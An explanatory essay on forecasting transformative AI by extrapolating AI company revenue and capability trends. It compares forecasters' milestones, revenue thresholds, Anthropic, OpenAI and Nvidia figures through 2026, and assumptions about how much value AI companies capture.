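# Forecasting transformative AI from revenue and from capabilities

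## What is being forecast, and how an extrapolation works

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy, or the pace of research, on the scale of the industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive vary widely. In the spring of 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) presents both views and argues for a date between them.

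Some forecasters poll experts, or weigh the arguments and rely on their own judgement. Others take a quantity with a measured history and extend its trend. The quantity may be the revenue of AI companies, which the forecaster extends until it reaches the scale of the world economy. Or it may be a measure of what AI systems can do, such as their scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the length of the tasks they complete, or how much they speed up AI research.

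Two people can extend the same sort of trend and get forecasts that differ by years. In April 2025 Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, extended the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia and estimated that it would take seven to eight years for AI to be able to do every job that people do from a computer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extended the revenue of the companies that sell AI models and got about four years. Both assumed that revenue would multiply by a constant factor every year, but they differed on whose revenue to count, how fast it was growing and how high it would be when AI reached that point.

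### The four parts of an extrapolation

A forecast of this kind starts from a series, meaning a quantity measured over time. The forecaster fits a growth curve to the series, chooses a threshold, and finds the date when the curve reaches it. The forecast also needs a link, often left unstated, which is the reason for believing that the milestone has happened once the series reaches the threshold.

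Revenue is an uncertain measure of how much human work AI can do. Suppose the milestone is AI doing all the remote work people are now paid for, and the revenue threshold is what they currently earn for it. Competition might push the price of AI labour so low that AI did all of this work for a fraction of that amount, and the milestone would then pass long before revenue reached the threshold. Revenue could also reach the threshold through services that no human worker ever sold, even if AI had not taken over the remote work. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives revenue some weight but acknowledges that it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything).

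Measures of capability have the same problem. One popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they do not know which time horizon would amount to fully automating coding, or whether any finite one would.

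A forecaster can also pair any data series with any milestone. Someone in the discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested using revenue to forecast a narrow technical milestone, the automation of coding. If income from AI coding tools looked set to pass the combined income of all software engineers, that would be a sign that AI was close to this milestone.

### The formula

If a series has the value P today and multiplies by a factor g each year, then after t years it stands at P × g^t. Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

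years = ln(threshold / present value) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an industry earns $100 billion a year, its revenue triples every year, and the threshold is $10 trillion. The threshold is 100 times the present value, ln(100) is 4.61, ln(3) is 1.10, and the wait is 4.2 years. The table repeats the sum for other thresholds and growth factors, always starting from $100 billion.

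| Threshold | Revenue doubles yearly | Revenue triples yearly | Revenue quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $10 trillion | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| $100 trillion | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

Reading down a column shows how much an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date. If a forecaster sets the threshold ten times too high or too low, the date is off by about two years if revenue triples annually, and by about three if it doubles. The shift is the same however distant the threshold is. A tenfold error in the present value shifts the date by the same amount in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* similarly treats growth of 3x a year as roughly 10x every two years.

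Errors in the growth rate, by contrast, multiply the whole wait. If revenue doubles each year instead of tripling as expected, the wait is about 1.6 times as long, which adds just over a year on the way to $1 trillion and nearly four on the way to $100 trillion. So when growth is fast, the choice of threshold affects the date less than it seems to, and for a distant threshold the growth rate deserves most of the scrutiny.

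In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year. It found that this revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The formula gives 6.0 years, which matches that result.

All of this assumes that the growth factor stays constant, which it may not. In the example, revenue rises by $200 billion in the first year. If it kept rising by $200 billion a year (linear growth), it would take 49.5 years to reach $10 trillion, instead of 4.2. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), revenue would reach $10 trillion in a little over three years, and the formula would give infinite revenue after a little over six. All three curves are at about $300 billion after one year, so a short run of data does little to distinguish them, but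 the choice of curve changes the date far more than a tenfold change in the threshold does.

Forecasters also don't necessarily believe the date their formula gives. Erdil got seven to eight years from his extrapolation, but his median, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not, was about 20 years away, because he expected revenue growth to slow. He put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at around 30%. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved his model's median later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Comparing one person's extrapolation with another's median can therefore make them seem to disagree when they don't.

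### The milestones

"Transformative AI" is too loose a term to date, so each forecaster replaces it with something more exact.

Erdil forecasts full remote work automation, the point at which AI can do all the jobs that people can do from a computer. In a discussion of a "drop-in remote worker" on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he specified that he meant literally everything, as opposed to most things. This standard is demanding because AI may not be able to do the last few per cent of jobs until years after it can do the rest.

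The AI Futures Project tracks a series of increasingly advanced AI capabilities, starting inside the AI companies. The least advanced one covered here is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test compares a company that has only AI coders with one that has only human coders. A real company would keep both, so AC could arrive without any engineers losing their jobs. The AI Futures Project also requires the AI to match the human coders while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Without a limit like this, a system that needs too much computing power to run at scale would qualify.

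The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR must also be able to automate coding, and it adds research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

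Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, not just AI research. In the AI Futures Project's working definition, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if someone brought it back to the present day and gave it the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

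TED-AI is therefore a lot like Erdil's milestone, but easier to reach because it leaves out the hardest 5% of jobs and requires only that the system exist. Greenblatt also separated existence from use when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, asked him how likely AI was to automate AI research within about four years. He gave the probability that the capability would exist, whether or not anyone was fully using it. Revenue measures only the work that somebody pays AI to do, so its natural milestones are economic. One example, which Greenblatt also tried to date, is the point at which AI accounts for 20% of US GDP, or roughly $6 trillion a year. An Automated Coder could be at work in one company for some time before the national accounts showed an effect on that scale.

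Some forecasts appear to disagree only because they are about different milestones. Erdil's median for remote work automation is around 2045. According to a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for US economic growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060. A reader who saw these dates without their milestones could think they came from two forecasters who disagreed by at least a decade.

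The wording of a question can shift forecasts even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. It is hard to see how machines could outperform people at every task but need another 69 years before they could do every job, so some of that gap must come from how people respond to the question. The survey found large framing effects elsewhere too. This is a reason to distrust any single survey date and to define milestones in detail. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to begin by turning Anthropic's talk of "powerful AI" into a testable claim.

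### What will happen, and what would happen if nobody slowed down

A forecast can also be unconditional, giving the overall chance that something will happen, or conditional, giving the chance that it will happen if something else is true. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, is conditional on no large-scale catastrophe, no significant supply chain disruption and no slowdown, whether imposed by governments or chosen by companies.

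Forecasters have not always been clear about whether their forecasts allow for slowdowns. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in an appendix that the project's supplementary materials implied the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November it forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

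A condition like this can determine whether an event is likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by a certain year if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is as likely as not. The unconditional chance is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%. The forecaster can therefore call the milestone likely if nobody slows development, but unlikely overall. The condition matters in practice because a slowdown is under discussion. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, one of his regular roundups of AI news, reports a second essay by Amodei on the need to pace the frontier, this time with proposals for legislation.

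Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask a conditional question usually want the answer to a causal one. If nobody slows AI development, the reason may be that AI never became alarming enough for anyone to try, perhaps because progress was disappointing. A forecast conditional on no slowdown will then include many worlds where progress is slow, and will give a later date than a forecast for the present world with the option of a slowdown removed. The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is closer to the causal question, which is more useful to anyone deciding whether to slow down.

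Even an extrapolation with no stated conditions assumes that whatever has driven the curve so far will continue, including investment, the supply of chips and the freedom to build.

### Cruxes

Forecasters who agree on the milestone and the condition can still disagree on the date. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used the same definition of AC, the same condition and the same model, but their median dates were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

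Looking for cruxes helps with the disagreement that remains. A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's conclusion. Many disputed questions are not cruxes. Erdil, for instance, assumed a particular rate at which revenue growth would slow. Correcting that rate would change his forecast date, but he said his conclusion did not depend on the exact figure, since any real slowdown would still put remote work automation decades away.

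One of the main reasons for Erdil's multi-decade forecast is that he doubts there will be a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without matching growth in computing hardware. He argues that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that adding researchers, human or artificial, does not supply the computing power and data that experiments require. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He also thinks the popular case for automating remote work in much less than ten years depends on a speed-up of this kind.

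This crux also partly explains why forecasters name different milestones. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* lists one dispute over whether transformation will come mainly from superhuman researchers or from the widespread automation of everyday tasks. Those who expect it from researchers focus on the dates of AC and SAR, because the rest should follow soon after. Mowshowitz reasons this way in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), writing that a SAR would quickly lead to a TED-AI, although he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%. Erdil does not expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general, and he expects no great acceleration until AI has already automated much of the economy. On his view, an AI that codes better than Anthropic's engineers would be an impressive product, but the automation of remote work would still be the milestone to forecast.

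## AI revenue: what is counted and how fast it has grown

Forecasters can measure AI revenue at several points in the supply chain, and the totals and growth rates differ several-fold depending on which point they choose. For example, a business pays the maker of an AI coding tool, which pays a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI to use its models. The developer rents computing power from a cloud company such as Amazon, which buys chips, many of them from Nvidia.

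### Whose revenue to count

The narrowest revenue series follows one developer, which can grow by taking customers from a rival while the world's total spending on AI stays the same. Epoch AI compared the two largest developers after each first reached $1 billion a year in revenue, and found that Anthropic grew about 10x a year and OpenAI about 3.4x. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, so some of its growth probably came from taking OpenAI's customers. The growth rate also depends on the period measured. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024*, OpenAI grew at a rate of 13.8x a year for most of 2023, when it was starting from very little, and at 3.2x a year from then until August 2025.

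Adding developers' revenues together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Forecasters can do this with a dataset from Epoch AI, which covers companies for which training their own models is a core business (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). It excludes cloud companies, chip makers, sellers of training data and companies that build applications on other firms' models. The figures come from company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI grades its confidence in each one.

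Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from that of its many other businesses. For a separate series, Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's revenue by comparing web traffic and app data for its Gemini models with the same data for ChatGPT and Claude. Most forecasters just add the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out little of the revenue of specialist AI companies. The Decoder, citing an analysis by The Information, put the revenue of 34 leading AI startups at close to $80 billion a year in mid-2026, with 89% of it going to those two.

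According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 7.5x in the first months of 2026. Growth may have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again. Epoch AI warns that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take that comparison literally.

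A broader total includes everyone who sells generative AI. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research newsletter Exponential View that this total was about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing payments that would otherwise be counted twice.

Because of those double counts, revenue from different points in the chain should not be added together. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Much of that spending was revenue for cloud companies, which had paid chip makers for the hardware. Adding Anthropic's revenue to Amazon's and Nvidia's would count some of the same dollars three times. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its Claude models. Some of the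 money they invest can therefore come back to them as sales.

Nvidia's sales also measure something different from the developers' revenue. A customer pays Anthropic for work that Claude has just done, while a cloud company buys chips for work it expects to sell over the next several years. Chip sales therefore depend on what investors and managers believe about future demand. Nvidia's sales also leave out part of the industry, because Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips that Google and Amazon designed.

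### Run rate and recognised revenue

AI companies usually announce a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Recognised revenue is what a company books over a past period under accounting rules. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is far higher than its recognised revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its recognised revenue for that year was $4.59 billion.

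Both figures can be right. If a company's run rate multiplies by g over a year at a steady pace and ends at R, its revenue for the year is

R × (1 − 1/g) / ln(g)

Anthropic began 2025 with a run rate of about $1 billion, so g was 9, and the formula gives $3.6 billion. The actual figure was higher because Anthropic grew faster earlier in the year than at the end.

A year's recognised revenue is the average of the run rate over that year, so it roughly matches the run rate at mid-year. If a forecaster uses Anthropic's 2025 recognised revenue of $4.59 billion as its position in December 2025, the starting value is about half what it should be. At growth of 3x a year, that makes the forecast about seven months too late. Mixing the two measures distorts the growth rate even more. Anthropic's recognised revenue was about $390 million in 2024, so comparing it with the December 2025 run rate of $9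 billion suggests growth of 23x in a year. Using the same measure for both years gives 9x for the run rate and 12x for recognised revenue.

Run rates also have no official definition. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis on a site for investors, points out that some companies annualise recent revenue and others annualise recent bookings. Epoch AI distinguishes run rate from annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales, though it thinks the two are similar for most AI companies.

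The run rates Anthropic announced can now be checked against its accounts. Fortune (2026) put the company's run rate at $47 billion in May 2026, and its recognised revenue for April to June, annualised by multiplying by four, was $46 billion. Press reports put the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, and annualised recognised revenue for July to September was $68 billion. Forecasters who relied on the announced figures before the accounts were public therefore had a roughly right estimate of the level of revenue.

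### Anthropic's accounts

The accounts became public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and an amended version with third-quarter figures on November 2. The shares began trading on November 19. US rules require an audit of a prospectus's full-year accounts but not of its part-year figures.

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. Mint reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, up 1,089% from 2024, which implies about $390 million for 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B* reports revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second.

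The amended prospectus reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. First-half revenue was $16.29 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the exact third-quarter figure as $16.96 billion, which is 47% more than in the second quarter.

The 2025 quarterly figures in the table below are calculated from later revenue and growth rates. For example, revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was up 1,206% on a year earlier, so revenue for the first nine months of 2025 must have been about $2.55 billion. The last column shows what each quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year.

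| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same growth for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | 2.1x | 21x |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8x | 10x |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5x | 5x |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3x | 29x |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4x | 36x |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5x | 4.6x |

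Growth slowed in the latest quarter, when Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identified this as the first quarter in which the company added fewer dollars than in the previous one. But revenue had grown by almost exactly the same factor at the end of 2025, and then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. One quarter of 1.5x growth is therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, and the two quarters before it were also weak evidence that Anthropic would grow thirtyfold in a year. Annualising raises the quarterly factor to the fourth power, so an ordinary quarterly fluctuation makes an enormous difference to the annual rate.

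### What distorts the figures

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the fee as a cost (gross booking), while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from such sales (net booking). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The fees Anthropic paid to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion over the year to the first half of 2026.

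Without those fees, Anthropic's first-half revenue would have been about a sixth lower. Its third-quarter revenue was $7 billion higher than OpenAI's, but subtracting the fees would cut that lead to about $4 billion if they took the same share as before. The fees matter much less for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, because lowering the starting value by a sixth delays the forecast by only two months if revenue triples annually. The growing share of marketplace sales has also inflated Anthropic's growth since 2023, but by a sixth at most, while its revenue grew several hundredfold.

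Anthropic's billing makes its run rate less secure than the word "annual" suggests. In the first half of 2026, 80% of its revenue came from billing by usage, mostly for tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that many customers have made no long-term commitment. A software company that sells annual subscriptions has contracts behind most of its run rate. A run rate based on usage instead assumes that customers will choose to spend as much in each of the next eleven months as they did last month.

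Billing by usage also makes revenue depend on prices, which have been falling. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A customer who switched could complete about 1.7 times as many tasks for the same spending. Revenue can therefore understate growth in the amount of work done. It can also overstate the amount of useful work, since customers pay for the tokens an AI agent uses on failed attempts.

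Murthy Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, notes that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies. That share amounts to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic cut these customers off in August. According to a Barron's article carried by Mint, they probably included other AI labs that were training their own models on Claude's responses. A forecaster has some reason to leave this revenue out, because a rival that buys Claude's output as training material is not paying for it to do the sort of work that full remote work automation would cover.

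The cut-off could also have contributed to the third-quarter slowdown. Suppose these customers supplied 6% of revenue in the second quarter and 3% in the third, when they were gone for part of the quarter. Revenue from everyone else would then have grown 1.51x in the third quarter, compared with 1.47x for total revenue. That explains very little of the fall from 2.4x, unless the violators did most of their spending in the spring.

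### OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. An anonymous source in a Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, said that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and nearly threefold from a year earlier. OpenAI declined to comment. This figure is less certain than Anthropic's, although The Information had already reported the same amount in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

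Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says OpenAI told investors its annual run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, and mentions another report of $70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarter's $10 billion in revenue much better. A run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in September alone, which would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together. But OpenAI's run rate in August was already above $40 billion, or more than $3.3 billion a month. The $70 billion figure is probably based on something other than recognised revenue.

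Nvidia is a listed company and publishes its results every quarter, though only its full-year accounts are audited. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, up 103% on a year earlier. Data centre sales, which are mostly AI hardware, were $107.6 billion, up 110%. These sales were four times what Anthropic and OpenAI together earned from customers in roughly the same period.

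The largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) bought $60.1 billion of this. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers rose 71%. Total data centre sales have grown much more steadily than the developers' revenue. They rose 21% in the latest quarter, equivalent to 2.1x a year, which matches the actual growth over the past year.

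### How the choice moves the date

The table below applies the formula for constant growth to each series, with an arbitrary threshold of $10 trillion a year. The starting value is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Each series has two growth rates, one measured over the past year and one over the latest quarter. For OpenAI, the calculation uses 2.9x for "nearly threefold" and 48% for "nearly 50%".

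| Series | Starting value | Growth over past year | Years to $10 trillion | Latest quarter's growth, annualised | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 12x | 2.0 | 4.6x | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 2.9x | 5.2 | 4.8x | 3.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $108 billion | 5.6x | 2.6 | 4.7x | 2.9 |
| Nvidia data centre sales | $430 billion | 2.1x | 4.2 | 2.1x | 4.1 |

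The same threshold and formula give waits ranging from two years to just over five. Neither developer's revenue is a good guide by itself, because the past year includes the months in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Their combined revenue gives nearly the same wait whichever period the forecaster uses. It also comes closest to the amount people pay for AI to do things, which is what a revenue forecast is meant to track. However, Epoch AI calls extending recent trends an aggressive way to forecast revenue, because growth this fast often slows as companies get larger.

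Nvidia's revenue starts much higher than the developers' but grows much more slowly, which is one reason Erdil's extrapolation took longer than Greenblatt's to reach full remote work automation. Nvidia would reach annual revenue of $1 trillion in a little over a year, before the two developers combined, but would take more than seven years to reach $100 trillion, against about four for the developers. Using the same threshold for both isn't quite a fair comparison, however, because chips are only one of the costs of supplying AI. By the time Nvidia was selling $10 trillion of chips a year, customers would have to be paying considerably more than that for AI, or investors would have to be covering the difference.

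## How much revenue would mark transformative AI

Published revenue thresholds range from $100 billion to $100 trillion a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has already passed the lowest threshold. Forecasters differ on which milestone the revenue would mark and whose revenue to count. They also differ on prices, such as how much of a $50,000 annual salary would go to the company selling the AI that takes over the job.

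### Where the thresholds come from

Erdil starts from the wages of the people whose work AI would take over. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. On a GDP of about $27 trillion, those jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is roughly a quarter of the world's, so he multiplies by four to get $30 trillion. He then lowers this to $20 trillion because these jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

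The 46% comes from Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). To estimate how much work could continue during the pandemic, they classified US occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home, and found that 37% of jobs qualified. They regard this as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. The jobs that qualified pay more than average, so they account for 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman applied the same classification to 85 other countries and found lower shares in poorer ones. That supports the direction of Erdil's adjustment, though its size is his own rough judgement.

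The CEPR summary *How many jobs can be done at home?* warns against using the share of work that can be done remotely to estimate economic output, because remote jobs and other jobs probably complement each other. An architect can work from a computer, but the drawings are worth little unless somebody puts up the building. If AI made architects' work abundant while builders stayed scarce, extra drawings would sell for very little. The total wages now paid for remote work can therefore overstate what anyone would pay for the same work once AI could supply unlimited amounts of it.

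Erdil's threshold does not allow for such a fall in price, because he requires AI revenue to equal the whole wage bill. He also extrapolates Nvidia's revenue, which is only part of what customers pay for AI. If AI companies as a whole spent a little under half of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, customers would have to pay more than $40 trillion a year for AI, twice the wage bill he started from, before Nvidia could earn $20 trillion.

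Greenblatt accepts the $20 trillion as the value of the work but assumes that AI companies will receive only 10% of it, so his threshold for full remote work automation is $2 trillion.

Greenblatt uses the same 10% for his other milestone, the point at which AI accounts for 20% of US GDP. That would be about $6 trillion, so AI companies would need $600 billion in US revenue. Greenblatt assumes that half of all AI revenue comes from the United States, so the worldwide equivalent is about $1.2 trillion. He acknowledges that AI companies might keep more than 10%, or that GDP might miss much of the value, and suggests that the effect on GDP could be three to five times revenue instead of ten. The threshold for US revenue would then be $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion.

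Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects the leading AI company to be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. He defines AGI as the point at which AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the humans did. He based the lower figure on timing rather than on an estimate of what such an AI would earn. Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 if it kept growing tenfold a year, and Larsen thought AGI was unlikely before then.

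Larsen does base his upper figure on an economic argument. He reasons that if one company earned 10% of world GDP, the whole AI industry would probably earn 50–100% of world GDP, and AI that valuable would have to be AGI. But in mid-2026, Anthropic received between a quarter and a third of the world's spending on generative AI, according to Exponential View estimates cited by Epoch AI. At that ratio, if the leading company earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn $30 trillion to $40 trillion. That would be far more than any industry earns today, but a smaller share of the economy than Larsen supposed.

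*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's model, uses the highest threshold. It extrapolates AI revenue to the point where that revenue makes up most of world GDP, which it takes to be $100 trillion. The comparison is loose because GDP counts each dollar of output once, while a company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using revenue to forecast the Automated Coder (AC) as well. Each of its forecasters guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when AC has just arrived. They give revenue less weight than coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, partly because they have a clearer idea of what uplift an AC would provide. The discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* includes a suggestion to replace the guess with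 the combined income of all software engineers, which can be measured. This would apply Erdil's method to a single occupation, and it has the same weakness if AI coding becomes cheap.

| Threshold (per year) | Whose revenue | Milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $10 trillion (Larsen) | Leading AI company | AI research depends more on AIs than on humans | AGI unlikely in 2026; 10% of world GDP |
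| $600 billion (Greenblatt) | AI companies, US sales only | AI accounts for 20% of US GDP | 10% of $6 trillion |
| $2 trillion (Greenblatt) | AI companies, worldwide | Full remote work automation | 10% of $20 trillion |
| $20 trillion (Erdil) | Nvidia | Full remote work automation | World wages for remote work |
| $100 trillion (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*) | Leading AI companies | AGI | Size of the world economy |
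| Each forecaster's guess (AI Futures Project) | Leading AI company | Automated Coder | Judgement |

Erdil and Greenblatt agree on the milestone and on the value of the work, but their revenue thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The entire difference comes from the value capture share they assume, which is the fraction of the value AI creates that AI companies receive as revenue.

### How much of the value AI companies will keep

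Suppose an AI can do work that a business now pays someone $100,000 a year to do, and the computing power to run it costs $10,000. If only one company sells such an AI, it can charge close to $100,000. If several companies sell equally good ones, they can undercut each other to win customers, and the price falls towards $10,000. The business keeps the savings at first, but its competitors can buy the same AI, so they all end up cutting their prices and most of the gain passes to their customers.

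In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of such gains innovators have kept in the past. In his model, an innovation lowers the cost of producing something, and the innovator sets a price to keep a fraction of the saving as profit, beyond the normal return on investment. He compared profit margins with productivity growth in US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving in the first year. Based on data on how often companies renew patents, he assumed that imitation and competition then reduce this share by about 20% a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, innovators kept 2.2% of the gains, with estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%.

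Nordhaus's 2.2% measures extra profit, while Greenblatt's 10% measures revenue, which also has to cover the cost of running the AI. So the lower figure doesn't mean Greenblatt was too generous to AI companies. In the example, a company that kept 7% of the $90,000 saving would charge $6,300 on top of the $10,000 running cost, so its revenue would be about 16% of the wage it replaced.

The table applies the same sum to Erdil's $20 trillion, assuming throughout that AI companies keep 7% of the saving.

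| Cost of running AI, as a share of the human wage | Price, as a share of the human wage | Revenue if AI did all remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | $1.6 trillion |
| 3.2% | 10% | $2 trillion |
| 10% | 16% | $3.3 trillion |
| 50% | 54% | $10.7 trillion |
| 100% | 100% | $20 trillion |

Greenblatt's 10% in effect assumes that AI will do remote work for about a thirtieth of what people charge. Erdil's threshold makes sense if AI costs about as much as the people it replaces, and he has separate reasons to expect roughly that early on. He argues that AI's cost advantage shrinks as it takes on harder tasks, and that the first systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. In April 2025 he estimated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 (then a standard Nvidia AI chip) or equivalent. That was about the same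 as world output per person, and it had not grown since ChatGPT came out. If he is right about costs, the threshold belongs near the bottom of the table. If running costs fall quickly after the first such systems appear, the threshold moves up the table within a few years, and revenue might never reach $20 trillion.

Revenue can rise even when prices fall. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by half. AI companies have repeatedly cut the price of a given task while their revenue has multiplied, so demand has so far grown faster than prices have fallen. Demand for existing remote work must have some limit, since a company needs only so much accounting. But if AI is cheap, customers might also buy work that nobody would pay a person to do.

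More direct evidence comes from surveys of people who use chatbots. Consumer surplus is the gap between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each American they surveyed whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by the number of users, these figures imply that annual consumer surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion over that period. AI companies' consumer revenue for 2025 was an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide.

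If the value of the tools is the consumer surplus plus the revenue, the companies captured about 11% of it in 2025. The true share was lower, because the revenue figure is global while the surplus figure covers only the United States. Two of the economists made an earlier estimate using US figures for both. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their *Wall Street Journal* article, which put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion and US revenue at roughly $7 billion. Collis calculates from these figures that consumers received about 93% of the gains, which leaves 7% for the companies.

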